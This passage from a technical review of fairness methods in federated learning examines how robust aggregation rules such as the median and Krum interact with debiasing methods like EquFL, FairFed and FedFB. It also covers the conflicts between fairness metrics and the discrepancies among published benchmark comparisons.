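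The median has no such property. Suppose five clients of equal size send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −2.0 for one parameter, and the fifth client mostly serves a minority group. The mean is 0.4 and the median is 1.0. The median would still be 1.0 if the fifth client had not taken part.

Suppose reweighing changes the fifth client's update from −1.0 to −2.0. The FedAvg result moves from 0.6 to 0.4, but the median stays at 1.0, so under the median the client's correct debiasing has no effect on the global model. The trimmed mean, dropping one value from each end, gives 0.97 either way, and Krum still picks one of the updates of 1.0.

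The median can also create unfairness when every client's model is fair. Suppose a linear model has three features, each of which is on average one unit higher in group A than in group B at every client. The difference between the groups' average scores is then the sum of the three parameters. Three clients train models with parameters (3, −1, −2), (0, 2, −2) and (0, −1, 1). Each set sums to zero, so each model gives the two groups the same average score. The average of the three models, (1, 0, −1), also sums to zero, but the coordinate-wise median is (0, −1, −2), which gives group A an average score 3 points lower than group B's. Averaging preserves this kind of fairness for linear models, but the median may not, because it chooses each parameter separately and can take them from different clients.

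### Several local steps and missing clients

FedAvg matches pooled training exactly only when clients take one local step per round. Suppose two equal-sized clients train a one-parameter model with losses $\theta^2/2$ and $2(\theta-10)^2$. Pooled training and FedAvg with one local step per round both settle at 8. With two local steps and a learning rate of 0.25, FedAvg settles at about 7.0. With very many steps, each client reaches its own best value, 0 or 10, and the average is 5. Sample weights that would balance the pooled data can therefore produce a different model from pooled training when clients train for several passes between averages.

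Random client sampling preserves the average effect of a correction under FedAvg but does not restore it under the median. If the server draws three of the five clients in the earlier example at random, the mean varies from round to round but still averages 0.4 over many rounds. The median of any three is either 0.9 or 1.0, so it is never the minority client's value.

Rychener and colleagues' convergence proof allows for partial participation and multiple local steps, but only for FedAvg with randomly chosen clients. As they say, their penalty can also be used with most other federated algorithms, but the proof does not cover those uses. *FedGreed* (2025), a robust aggregation method that selects client updates by their loss, cites findings that assuming full participation or a single local step can significantly affect how well aggregation rules work. A robust rule that looks harmless with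 one local step may therefore behave differently in a realistic federation.

### Whether robust rules harm minority groups

Robust rules treat unusual updates as suspicious, but a client that serves a minority group may send them for legitimate reasons. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) called for more work on the potential tension between privacy, fairness and robustness. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) reported brief experiments in which fairness and robustness fell as clients' data differed more, sometimes much faster than accuracy did.

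According to Salazar and colleagues, later work by Touat and colleagues showed that classical robust rules can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. Rance and Svoboda (2025) argue in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* that robust rules remove the uncommon models that fairness methods try to amplify, and that combining the two often produces an unfair model.

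This can happen without any attacker. *BOBA* (2022) tested robust rules on clients that held different mixtures of classes, and compared each model's accuracy on each class with that of plain averaging. Models trained with the coordinate-wise median or Krum failed completely on some classes. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which use more of the clients' updates, did better, although Multi-Krum could still do noticeably worse on particular classes when its overall accuracy was good. These are image or text classes, so the experiment shows how a rule can lose rare data but does not measure a gap between demographic groups.

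Evidence from real institutions is more mixed. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, compared eight aggregation rules on medical datasets that divide naturally among four to six hospitals or regions. The table shows results for two of them when no client attacked and every client had equal weight. It gives balanced accuracy over several types of lesion for skin images, and ordinary accuracy for heart disease.

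| Rule | Skin images, average | Skin images, worst centre | Heart disease, average | Heart disease, worst hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 49.6% | 43.8% | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| Median | 44.3% | 37.1% | 72.8% | 69.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 39.5% | 72.8% | 69.8% |
| Krum | 23.2% | 17.7% | Not valid | Not valid |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0% | 36.8% | Not valid | Not valid |
| Centred clipping | 49.4% | 43.5% | 73.4% | 70.7% |

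On skin images, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum all made the model worse, both on average and at the worst-served centre. On heart disease, the median improved both results. The trimmed mean is identical to the median there because there are only four hospitals. Krum and Multi-Krum were not valid choices for the heart data because they need at least five clients to tolerate one bad client.

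Malkani found that the median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping discounted clients whose updates were far from the consensus, whatever their size. On heart disease, the median gave the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, about half of an equal share of influence. On skin images, it did the same to the largest centre, and the smallest centre gained influence. A client that mostly serves a minority group therefore risks losing influence if its patients' data lead to very different updates. Malkani measured performance by hospital, not by patients' sex or race, so the study does not show how often this happens to demographic groups.

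Weighting the median by sample size can also let one client determine the result. The largest skin-image centre held 53.4% of the training data, so the weighted median always equalled that centre's value, whatever the other five sent. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under FedAvg with the same weights. The five smaller centres gained almost nothing from taking part. FairFed's weights could cause the same failure if a server used them in a weighted median, because one client's weight can grow to more than half of the total.

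Centred clipping was the safest of the robust rules in these tests. It shortens updates that lie too far from a reference point, but still counts them. In the five-client example, with a reference point of zero and a limit of 1.1, one pass would shorten the minority client's update from −2.0 to −1.1. The average would then be 0.58, between the unclipped mean of 0.4 and the median of 1.0. The minority client would still influence the model, but an update of −2.0 would have no more effect than one of −1.1.

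Fairness methods can also make honest clients look more suspicious. *FUSE* (2026) studies a client-fairness method that multiplies each client's update by a power of its loss. If the power is 1, a client with a loss of 0.9 sends an update three times as long as it would with a loss of 0.3. The server cannot tell from length alone whether a long update comes from a client the model serves badly or from a malicious one. *FUSE* uses a small, trusted set of labelled data at the server to tell them apart. Reweighing can cause similar confusion when rare records receive very large weights.

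### EquFL under four other rules

EquFL avoids part of this problem because the server adds its correction after combining the clients' updates, so no robust rule can filter the correction out. Yu and colleagues tested this on the Income-Sex census task with the median, trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and DeepSight, a defence that inspects clients' models for signs of tampering.

| Rule | Equalized odds gap, rule alone | With EquFL | Demographic parity gap, rule alone | With EquFL |
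|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.0611 | 0.0335 | 0.0934 | 0.0266 |
| Median | 0.0613 | 0.0374 | 0.0925 | 0.0493 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.0613 | 0.0363 | 0.0918 | 0.0475 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.0570 | 0.0355 | 0.0922 | 0.0453 |
| DeepSight | 0.0192 | 0.0112 | 0.0093 | 0.0087 |

EquFL reduced both the equalized odds gap and the demographic parity gap under every aggregation rule. Under the first three robust rules, it cut the equalized odds gap by about 40%, nearly as much as the 45% under FedAvg. It cut the demographic parity gap by about 50%, compared with 71% under FedAvg, so its performance depends partly on the rule.

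The test was also easy. Without EquFL, the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum had almost the same gaps as FedAvg. Every state has plenty of men and women, so no client's update was likely to stand out because of its residents' sex. A federation in which a few unusual clients hold one group's data would be a harder test. The results support the claim that EquFL works with these robust rules, but they include no other debiasing method under them, so they do not show that local reweighing or FedFB would fail.

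DeepSight's results are harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues do not report accuracy for these runs. Its predictive parity gap was 0.1215, compared with 0.0343 under FedAvg, but its other gaps were very small even without EquFL. A model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction could produce this pattern, so the small gaps may not indicate a useful model.

When EquFL is used with a robust aggregation rule, it can also miss the clients that the rule excludes. If the median has excluded a minority client throughout the early rounds, the saved global models contain little information about that client's data, so the synthetic records are unlikely to reflect it. The correction would then reduce the gap only among people whose data the rule had already included.

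Both of EquFL's theorems assume FedAvg, but for different reasons. The first is that the model converges to the optimum of the average loss, which requires the server to average the clients' updates. Suppose the five numbers in the earlier example are the parameter values that best suit each client, and each client's loss is the squared distance from its own value. FedAvg converges to 0.4, which minimizes the average loss. The median converges to 1.0, so the theorem would be false if the server used the median instead.

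The second theorem, which compares a single step with and without the correction, uses FedAvg only to limit the length of the combined update. The same argument would work, with different constants, for any rule whose output has a known maximum length, as long as the theorem's other assumptions still hold.

### Why secure aggregation favours sums

The random numbers in secure aggregation cancel only when the server adds all the messages. In the earlier example, three clients held 20, 30 and 40 and sent 85, 85 and 20. The messages give the correct sum, but their median is 85 instead of 30. Krum would also fail, because the distances between masked updates are meaningless.

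Methods that rely on sums, such as FairFed, FedFB and FedGFT, have a practical advantage because they can collect their fairness figures under the same protocol that protects the model updates. A server that uses the median or Krum must either see individual updates or use more elaborate cryptography, such as the multi-party computation in *PrivFairFL*.

Fairness figures also must be summed, even if the server combines the models in another way. In the FairFed example, three banks' contributions to the global gap were −0.02, 0.03 and −0.16, which sum to −0.15. Their median is −0.02, and multiplying it by three gives −0.06, less than half the true gap. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) found the same problem with real data. Local demographic parity gaps were widely spread around the true gap, so their median was wrong even when every auditor was honest. On one task, trimming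 more values raised the share of cases wrongly judged fair from 20% to 35%.

A compromise called bucketing puts clients into random groups, averages the updates within each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Secure aggregation could hide the individual updates within each group. *BOBA* found that bucketing reduced the bias against unusual clients but also made the rules less robust. Bucketing also needs many clients to work well. With six clients in pairs, the server has only three averages to compare. If a sixth client with an update of 1.0 joined the earlier example, the pairs might average 1.05, 0.95 and −0.5. The median would be 0.95, still far from the overall mean of 0.5.

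### When the dependence matters in practice

Depending on FedAvg is a minor limitation for a dozen banks that know each other and have signed contracts. They can protect their updates with secure aggregation, which still gives the server the average that FedAvg needs. Many common variations, such as adding momentum at the server, also start from an average of the updates, so methods that need sums can usually run with those variations too.

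Dependence on FedAvg matters much more when the server cannot trust its clients and each group's data are concentrated at a few of them. A robust aggregation rule could then discard the updates that a debiasing method relies on. An app on millions of phones may meet both conditions, since anyone can install it and most phones have a single user. If groups are spread evenly across clients, honest clients' updates differ less by group, and the choice of rule should affect fairness less, as in the Income-Sex test.

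Going back to FedAvg to protect minority clients can leave the model vulnerable to malicious ones. When the largest centre in Malkani's skin-image test turned malicious, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by 17.6 percentage points under FedAvg with sample-size weights and by 2.9 points under unweighted centred clipping, not counting the effect of losing that centre's honest data. Malkani recommends either unweighted centred clipping or a rule that selects updates without regard to client size and then weights them. These recommendations are based on three datasets and simple models, and neither rule guarantees that a fairness correction keeps its full strength.

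Post-processing avoids the conflict during training, but it cannot recover what the model failed to learn from clients that the robust aggregation rule excluded. A federation that needs such a rule can check for this loss by training once with FedAvg in a trusted pilot and once with the robust rule. It can then use securely aggregated totals to compare the two models' global fairness gaps and error rates for each group.

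## What is lost when a method is built for one fairness metric

Yu and colleagues also criticise earlier debiasing methods for being tailored to a single fairness metric. This matters because the metrics conflict whenever groups have different base rates, meaning that the outcome is more common in one group than in another.

Suppose 50% of applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only 20% in group B. In both groups, a model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default, so the equalized odds gap is zero. The model approves 45% of group A (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) and 24% of group B (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), a demographic parity gap of 0.21. Of the applicants it approves, 89% repay in group A (0.40 out of 0.45) and 67% in group B (0.16 out of 0.24), a predictive parity gap of 0.22.

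Better training would not remove these gaps. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $T$ its true positive rate and $F$ its false positive rate. The model approves a share $F + p(T-F)$ of the group. If $T$ and $F$ are the same in both groups, then

$$\text{demographic parity gap} = |p_A - p_B|\,(T-F)$$

Here the gap is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if $T = F$, in which case the model cannot tell good applicants from bad ones. If the base rates differ, the gap grows as the model gets better at telling them apart.

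### The impossibility theorems

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a high score. The company that sold the scores replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both could be true. If $V$ is the share of positive predictions that are correct, then in any group

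$$F = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-V}{V}\cdot T$$

If two groups have the same $V$ and $T$ but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives. In the loan example, raising $V$ to 89% in group B while keeping $T$ at 0.8 would require a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.025, which is a quarter of group A's.

Some pairs of metrics remain compatible. The table shows three ways of treating group B, each with a true positive rate of 80%, while the decisions for group A stay the same.

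| What else is equal across groups | Group B's false positive rate | Group B's approval rate | Group B's approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (equalized odds) | 10% | 24% | 67% |
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 36% | 45% | 36% |
| Share of approvals that are correct (predictive parity) | 2.5% | 18% | 89% |

The equal opportunity gap is zero in every row, so a method that targets only that gap could produce any of these outcomes.

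Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They showed that scores can meet three conditions at once only if both groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. The first condition is calibration within each group, meaning that scores match actual frequencies. The second is that people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people with a negative outcome do too.

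For the proof, let $x$ and $y$ be the average scores of the positive and negative classes. In a calibrated group, the average score over everyone equals the base rate $p$, so $px + (1-p)y = p$. If $x$ is 0.8, then $y$ must be 0.20 in group A and 0.05 in group B. The only values that satisfy the equation for two different base rates are $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

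In a federation, fairness metrics can conflict at every client but not in the combined data. Suppose two hospitals of the same size each have equal numbers of men and women. A disease affects 50% of men and 20% of women at one hospital, and 20% of men and 50% of women at the other, so overall 35% of each sex has it. A model with the error rates above would have no global gap on any of these metrics, but each hospital would have a demographic parity gap of 0.21 and a predictive parity gap of 0.22. The server could then treat the choice of metric as unimportant, even though each hospital would still have to choose one.

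### Two gaps in the same model

Ezzeldin and colleagues measured both the equal opportunity gap and the demographic parity gap of each model they trained. A negative gap means the disadvantaged group does worse, and a smaller $\alpha$ means the data is split more unevenly.

| Dataset | Method | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, α = 0.1 | FedAvg | −0.174 | −0.176 |
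| Adult, α = 0.1 | FairFed with reweighing | −0.017 | −0.116 |
| Adult, α = 0.1 | FedFB | −0.019 | −0.093 |
| Adult, α = 5000 | FedFB | −0.012 | −0.156 |
| COMPAS, α = 0.1 | FedAvg | −0.065 | −0.137 |
| COMPAS, α = 0.1 | FairFed with fair linear representations | 0.037 | −0.018 |

On the Adult dataset, FairFed with reweighing removed 90% of the equal opportunity gap but only 34% of the demographic parity gap. Most of the remaining demographic parity gap is explained by different base rates, since about 31% of men and 11% of women in the dataset have high incomes. A model with a true positive rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 8% for both sexes would have about the same accuracy as FairFed, 83%, and still have a demographic parity gap of 0.09.

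The two FedFB results have nearly the same equal opportunity gap, but one has a much larger demographic parity gap. On COMPAS, which group is worse off depends on the metric. Compared with the other group, the group that FedAvg disadvantaged has a higher true positive rate under FairFed but still receives fewer positive predictions.

For each method, Ezzeldin and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best equal opportunity gap, so these results do not mean that FairFed missed its target. They also describe a version of FairFed that tracks the demographic parity gap, but they do not include it in their main comparison.

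Changing the metric in FairFed also has a limited effect, because the clients' local methods do the debiasing and each was designed for a particular metric. Kamiran and Calders designed reweighing to reduce the demographic parity gap, although in this test it improved equal opportunity more than demographic parity.

### Which metrics can be added up across clients

FairFed and FedGFT both split the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps into contributions that the server can add up. *FedFACT* expresses the rate differences used in these two metrics and in equalized odds as weighted sums of entries in confusion matrices. Each client makes one matrix per group, which lists how often each true label occurs with each decision.

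The predictive parity gap does not split in this way. Suppose bank 1 approves 10 people from group A, of whom 9 repay, and bank 2 approves 90, of whom 45 repay. Overall, 54% of those approved repay, but the average of the two banks' rates is 70%. The server can calculate the overall rate by dividing the total number who repay by the total number approved. But each bank's weight in that rate depends on whom the model approves, which makes the gap harder to divide into training objectives for the clients.

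Setting a target in advance would avoid this, though the federation would have to agree on the target. For example, requiring 80% of approvals in each group to be correct is the same as requiring correct approvals minus 0.8 × all approvals to equal zero, and the federation's total for that quantity is the sum of the clients' values.

Consistency is harder still, because a person's nearest neighbours may be at another client. Suppose bank 1's applicants have incomes of 20, 30 and 50 (in thousands), bank 2's have incomes of 51 and 90, and the model approves everyone above 40. If the metric compares each applicant with one nearest neighbour, the applicant at bank 1 with an income of 50 appears to be treated inconsistently, because the nearest applicant at the same bank has an income of 30 and is refused. In the combined data, the nearest applicant has an income of 51 and is also approved. The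 average inconsistency over all five applicants is 0.2 when each bank uses only its own records and zero when they pool them, and no summary of each bank's own inconsistency could correct this error.

Ranking measures have a similar problem. One common measure is the probability that someone who would repay gets a higher score than someone who would default. Suppose bank 1 gives 0.9 to a woman who would repay and 0.8 to one who would default, and bank 2 gives 0.4 to a woman who would repay and 0.3 to one who would default. Each bank ranks its own applicants perfectly. Across the two banks, however, only three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, because bank 2's applicant who would repay scores lower than bank 1's applicant who would default. The server could approximate the measure by adding up histograms of the clients' scores for each group and label, but these reveal more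 than a single total would.

EquFL avoids these difficulties because its synthetic records are all on the server. The server can calculate consistency or a ranking measure on them as easily as demographic parity, but the results describe synthetic people.

### When the surrogate and the metric disagree

Most methods train on a smooth surrogate for the fairness metric, so a method can improve something slightly different from the metric it claims to support. For example, the demographic parity formula in FedFB (Zeng et al.) is exact for error counts but not for the smooth loss used in training.

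FedFB's version for equal opportunity uses a surrogate that compares the groups' average losses on people with a positive label. Suppose ten such people in group A all have a predicted probability of 0.6, while in group B eight have 0.9 and two have 0.12. With the usual logarithmic loss, the average is 0.51 in both groups, so the surrogate is almost zero. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the model approves all ten people in group A and only eight in group B, an equal opportunity gap of 0.20.

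EquFL's surrogate for predictive parity is computed on examples that are actually positive rather than those predicted positive, so it is closer to a surrogate for equal opportunity. In the opening example, two groups have equal true positive rates but a predictive parity gap of 0.22.

EquFL's consistency surrogate has a different flaw. It compares a person's loss with the losses of similar people, whereas consistency compares the predictions for them. Suppose the model gives two identical applicants a probability of 0.8, and one repays while the other defaults. The predictions are consistent, but the losses are 0.22 and 1.61. Training could reduce the difference in losses by moving both predictions to 0.5, which would make the model less useful and no more consistent.

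FedFACT avoids this mismatch in theory, but its results still depend on how well the model estimates probabilities and how many records each client has.

### More groups, attributes and outcomes

With more than two groups, even a single metric leaves a choice about how to combine the differences between them. EquFL's surrogate for equalized odds adds up the differences between all pairs of groups, while the metric itself takes the largest. Suppose four groups each have an average loss of 0.3 and a fifth has 0.8. The largest difference is 0.5 and the sum over all pairs is 2.0. If three groups had a loss of 0.3 and two had 0.7, the largest difference would be only 0.4, but the sum would be 2.4. Minimising the sum can therefore leave one group far behind the rest.

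FedFB compares every group with one reference group and adjusts separate weights for each. For equalized odds with five groups, it needs eight coefficients.

One metric name can also refer to different formulas. For equalized odds, *FedFACT* averages the differences in true and false positive rates, while Yu and colleagues take the larger of the two. Differences of 0.10 and 0.20 would give 0.15 under the first rule and 0.20 under the second. *FedFACT* also compares each group with the whole population instead of another group.

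Treating sex and race as separate attributes can hide unfairness to people in particular combinations of groups. Suppose a lender has 50 applicants in each of four groups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women. If it approves all the Black men and white women and nobody else, approval rates are 50% for each sex and each race. Michael Kearns and colleagues (2018) called this problem fairness gerrymandering.

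Checking every combination of sex, race and age requires much more data. Two sexes, five racial categories and three age bands make 30 groups, or 60 combinations of group and label with a binary label. A client with 600 records would average ten per combination, and some combinations would probably have none.

With more than two outcomes, the federation also has to decide which ones matter. A lender might approve 40% of both groups, but refuse 50% of one and send 10% to manual review, while refusing 10% of the other and sending 50% to review. A metric that covers only approvals would show no gap. *FedFACT* requires similar rates across groups for every outcome, which would detect the difference but adds more constraints for the model to meet.

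### Three meanings of "metric-agnostic"

Yu and colleagues describe EquFL as "fairness-metric agnostic". In their comparison table, they also apply this label to FedFB, but not to FairFed, local reweighing or fair linear representations. The term could mean that developers can swap one metric's formula for another and retrain, that one training run improves several metrics, or that nobody has to choose a metric at all.

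| Method | Can developers swap the metric? | Does one run target several metrics? | Does it remove the need to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFed | Yes, for a gap between two groups | No | No |
| FedFB | Yes, among three group metrics | No | No |
| FedFACT | Yes, among three group metrics, with adjustable limits | Possible in principle, because the limits can be combined | No |
| EquFL | Yes, for any metric with a usable surrogate | Only in an extended version | No |

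FairFed offers a limited choice of fairness metrics, since Ezzeldin and colleagues give formulas for two. EquFL offers the widest choice, but each new metric still needs a surrogate that works.

Yu and colleagues are also inconsistent about the other methods. When they discuss accuracy, they describe FairFed, FedFB, local reweighing and fair linear representations as general-purpose methods that aim to improve fairness on all metrics. They report the same accuracy for each of these methods under every metric, but EquFL's accuracy usually changes with the metric. This suggests that they trained each of the other methods once per dataset and EquFL once per metric. If so, EquFL's headline results combine the best scores of four different models.

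### What happens when EquFL targets one metric

Yu and colleagues made a fairer comparison on the Income-Sex census task by measuring each EquFL model on all four metrics. The table also includes their results for FedFB, and lower values are better throughout.

| Model | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Predictive parity gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.061 | 0.093 | 0.034 | 0.128 |
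| FedFB | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.031 | 0.124 |
| EquFL for equalized odds | 0.034 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| EquFL for demographic parity | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.068 |
| EquFL for predictive parity | 0.048 | 0.712 | 0.022 | 0.054 |
| EquFL for consistency | 0.101 | 0.141 | 0.123 | 0.095 |
| EquFL for all four | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.022 | 0.100 |

Training EquFL for equalized odds also reduced the demographic parity gap by a third, but it widened the predictive parity gap by 22%. Training it for demographic parity widened the predictive parity gap by 15%. The model trained for equalized odds had larger demographic and predictive parity gaps than FedFB, so EquFL's advantage partly depends on training a new model for each metric.

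Targeting consistency made the other three metrics worse by 65%, 51% and 258%. It even produced a worse consistency score than targeting any of the other metrics did. The flawed surrogate may be responsible. The models trained for the other three metrics were also less accurate, so they may have scored well on consistency partly by giving more people the same prediction.

The demographic parity gap of 0.712 for the predictive parity model is probably a copying error, because the exact figure, 0.7122, is also the model's accuracy on the same task. Such a large gap is also hard to reconcile with the model's equalized odds gap of 0.048. If true and false positive rates differ by at most 0.048 between groups, the demographic parity gap can be at most 0.048 larger than the difference in base rates. The base rates for men and women would therefore have to be at least 66 percentage points apart,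 but they are about 19 points apart in Adult, which has a similar task. Without the correct figure, the table cannot show how targeting predictive parity affects demographic parity.

### Targeting several metrics at once

To target all four metrics, the server computes a separate correction for each and merges them with the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Suppose one metric's gradient is (2, 0) and another's is (−1, 1). Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give the shortest average, (0.2, 0.6), and a small step in the opposite direction reduces both losses. If the gradients were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the shortest average would be zero, and no step could improve one metric without making the other worse.

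The combined version improved all four metrics over FedAvg, by 22% to 51%. It also beat the four earlier debiasing methods on every metric, although adding random noise did slightly better on consistency. These results are better evidence for EquFL than those from the separate models, because they come from a single model.

The improvement in Yu and colleagues' combined model is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which rule out perfect fairness on all these metrics but allow a model that starts out unfair on each to improve. The main weakness is that the paper does not report the combined model's accuracy. A model that is worse at distinguishing high earners from low earners can have smaller gaps on several metrics at once, so some of the improvement may come from worse predictions.

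### Who should choose the metric

One reply to the criticism is that methods should be built for a chosen metric, because the choice is a legal and moral decision that should not be hidden in an algorithm. The right metric depends on facts that a server cannot infer from model updates. If a group's recorded repayment rate is low partly because past lenders mistreated its members, equalising error rates against those records would preserve the effects of that mistreatment, and demographic parity may be easier to defend. If a disease really is more common in one group, demographic parity would require missed cases in that group or false alarms in the other.

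An algorithm can hide such a decision, as the combined version of EquFL does. Its weights depend on the lengths of the gradients, which have no moral meaning. If a programmer doubled the first loss in the example, its gradient would become (4, 0) and the weights would change to about 0.23 and 0.77. The model would then move in a different direction, and the priority given to each kind of fairness would change without anyone having decided to change it.

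This is a good argument against automatic compromises, but not against methods that let people change the metric. Such methods let a federation switch metrics after a court ruling, or use one for lending and another for medical screening, without rebuilding the system. FedFACT also makes users state how large a gap they will accept. On COMPAS, loosening the global limit from 0 to 0.04 in its post-processing form raised accuracy from 67.3% to 67.9% and the demographic parity gap from 0.014 to 0.056. Whether the added accuracy justifies the larger gap is also a moral question, but the people responsible can at least see the size of each change.

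Clients may still disagree about which metric to use. If one bank wants equal approval rates and another wants equal error rates, a single model cannot satisfy both when base rates differ between groups of applicants. The banks could agree on a common metric before training and report the others alongside it, or each could adjust the finished model to its own metric and accept that the global fairness gap may grow.

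## What head-to-head tests show and how realistic they are

Three papers compare FairFed with FedFB, and they disagree about which is fairer. The table gives the gaps as absolute values. As before, α = 0.1 means the groups are spread very unevenly across clients.

| Test by | Data | Metric | FairFed | FedFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ezzeldin and colleagues | Adult, α = 0.1 | Equal opportunity gap | 0.020 | 0.019 |
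| Ezzeldin and colleagues | COMPAS, α = 0.1 | Equal opportunity gap | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Adult, α = 0.1 | Demographic parity gap | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| Zeng and colleagues | COMPAS, α = 0.1 | Demographic parity gap | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| Yu and colleagues | Income-Sex | Equalized odds gap | 0.049 | 0.041 |
| Yu and colleagues | Employment-Sex | Equalized odds gap | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| Yu and colleagues | Health-Sex | Equalized odds gap | 0.057 | 0.048 |
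| Yu and colleagues | Income-Race | Equalized odds gap | 0.332 | 0.332 |

The first two rows show FairFed combined with FairBatch, the local method that FedFB also builds on. FairFed matches FedFB on Adult and beats it on COMPAS. Zeng and colleagues compared the two on five splits of each dataset, and FedFB had the smaller gap in every comparison except the Adult split in the table. Yu and colleagues, who developed neither method, found that FedFB did better on three of the four census tasks for equalized odds and on all four for demographic parity. FairFed did better on three for predictive parity.

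### Why the rankings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team trained FedFB to do. Ezzeldin and colleagues set it to reduce the equal opportunity gap, and Zeng and colleagues set it to reduce the demographic parity gap. Both teams reported FedFB's demographic parity gap for the same splits:

| Data | Tested by Ezzeldin and colleagues | Tested by Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
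| Adult, α = 0.1 | 0.093 (82.5% accurate) | 0.042 (79.9%) |
| Adult, α = 5000 | 0.156 (83.2%) | 0.060 (76.9%) |
| COMPAS, α = 0.1 | 0.133 (67.4%) | 0.006 (66.8%) |
| COMPAS, α = 5000 | 0.144 (67.7%) | 0.004 (66.6%) |

On COMPAS, FedFB removes either almost none of the gap or nearly all of it, with about the same accuracy. The Adult results are harder to compare because the smaller gaps come with lower accuracy. A model that is 76.9% accurate on Adult is barely more accurate than one that always predicts a low income.

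Tuning probably contributed too. Ezzeldin and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.02 for FedFB's step size, while Zeng and colleagues tried eight values up to 2, seven of them above 0.02. FedFB may therefore have adjusted too slowly in Ezzeldin and colleagues' tests, which would explain why it barely changed the equal opportunity gap on COMPAS.

Zeng and colleagues copied the FairFed figures in their comparison from the FairFed paper instead of running the method, and the figures don't match the later version of that paper. For the most uneven Adult split, the copied figures are a demographic parity gap of 0.021 and an accuracy of 77.5%. The later version lists 0.116 and 83.0% for FairFed with reweighing. The copied figures probably come from the earlier algorithm with exponential weights, so FairFed's one win in the comparison may have come from a method that Ezzeldin and colleagues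 have since replaced.

Choosing the fairest of several runs can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose eight settings all have a true gap of 0.05, and random error shifts each measurement by about 0.02. On average, the smallest of the eight measurements will be about 0.02. Ezzeldin and colleagues reported the settings with the best equal opportunity gap, but they averaged 20 runs before choosing, which reduces the error. Zeng and colleagues also kept the fairest setting, but they describe tuning by cross-validation on the training data, which avoids this bias if the test data played no part in the choice.

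Rankings can also change with the model and the number of clients. On Adult, FedFB and the ensemble of locally fair models had similar demographic parity gaps with a small neural network, but with logistic regression FedFB's gap was 0.002 and the ensemble's was 0.032. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, locally fair training produced a wider gap than plain FedAvg with two clients (0.429 versus 0.360) and four clients (0.491 versus 0.382), but a narrower gap with three (0.305 versus 0.406).

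### Random noise as a rival method

Yu and colleagues included two baselines that do not debias anything. In place of EquFL's correction, the server adds a random number to the update for each parameter. In one version the numbers come from a uniform distribution between −2 and 2, and in the other from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. A debiasing method should easily beat both. The results for Income-Sex were:

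| Method | Equalized odds gap | Change from FedAvg | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.061 | | 74.9% |
| Fair linear representations | 0.043 | −30% | 74.0% |
| Local reweighing | 0.048 | −21% | 73.9% |
| FairFed | 0.049 | −20% | 75.3% |
| FedFB | 0.041 | −33% | 74.2% |
| Uniform noise | 0.045 | −27% | 72.2% |
| Normal noise | 0.066 | +9% | 70.1% |
| EquFL | 0.034 | −45% | 70.8% |

Uniform noise left a smaller gap between groups than FairFed and local reweighing did, and came close to FedFB. This is probably because noise makes a model worse at telling high earners from low earners, which can shrink the differences between groups. Accuracy therefore helps to distinguish the methods. FedFB lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy and uniform noise lost 2.7, while FairFed became slightly more accurate. EquFL had the smallest gap but lost 4.1 points. Part of its advantage may come from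 the same effect, although normally distributed noise lost even more accuracy and widened the gap.

Results across several tasks are more convincing than a result on one task. Uniform noise slightly widened the equalized odds gap on Employment-Sex and Health-Sex. On Income-Race, it produced a smaller equalized odds gap than every method except EquFL, but widened the demographic parity gap by almost half, from 0.208 to 0.309. Unlike the noise, FedFB narrowed both gaps on all four census tasks, by 2% to 37%.

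Local reweighing had a smaller equalized odds gap than FairFed on all the census tasks except Income-Race, even though FairFed adds its client weights on top of local debiasing. FairFed's worst result was on Employment-Sex, where the demographic parity gap rose from 0.011 under FedAvg to 0.024. Accuracy on that task fell from 71.0% to 60.4%, whereas the model with normal noise was still 70.3% accurate.

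FairFed's accumulating weights could explain this failure. If β is too large for 51 clients with small starting weights, a few states could dominate the model over 100 rounds. Yu and colleagues do not report the value of β or describe a search for a good one. In the income test by Ezzeldin and colleagues, which used the same division into states, accuracy stayed near 80%. A poorly chosen β is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as a general weakness in FairFed.

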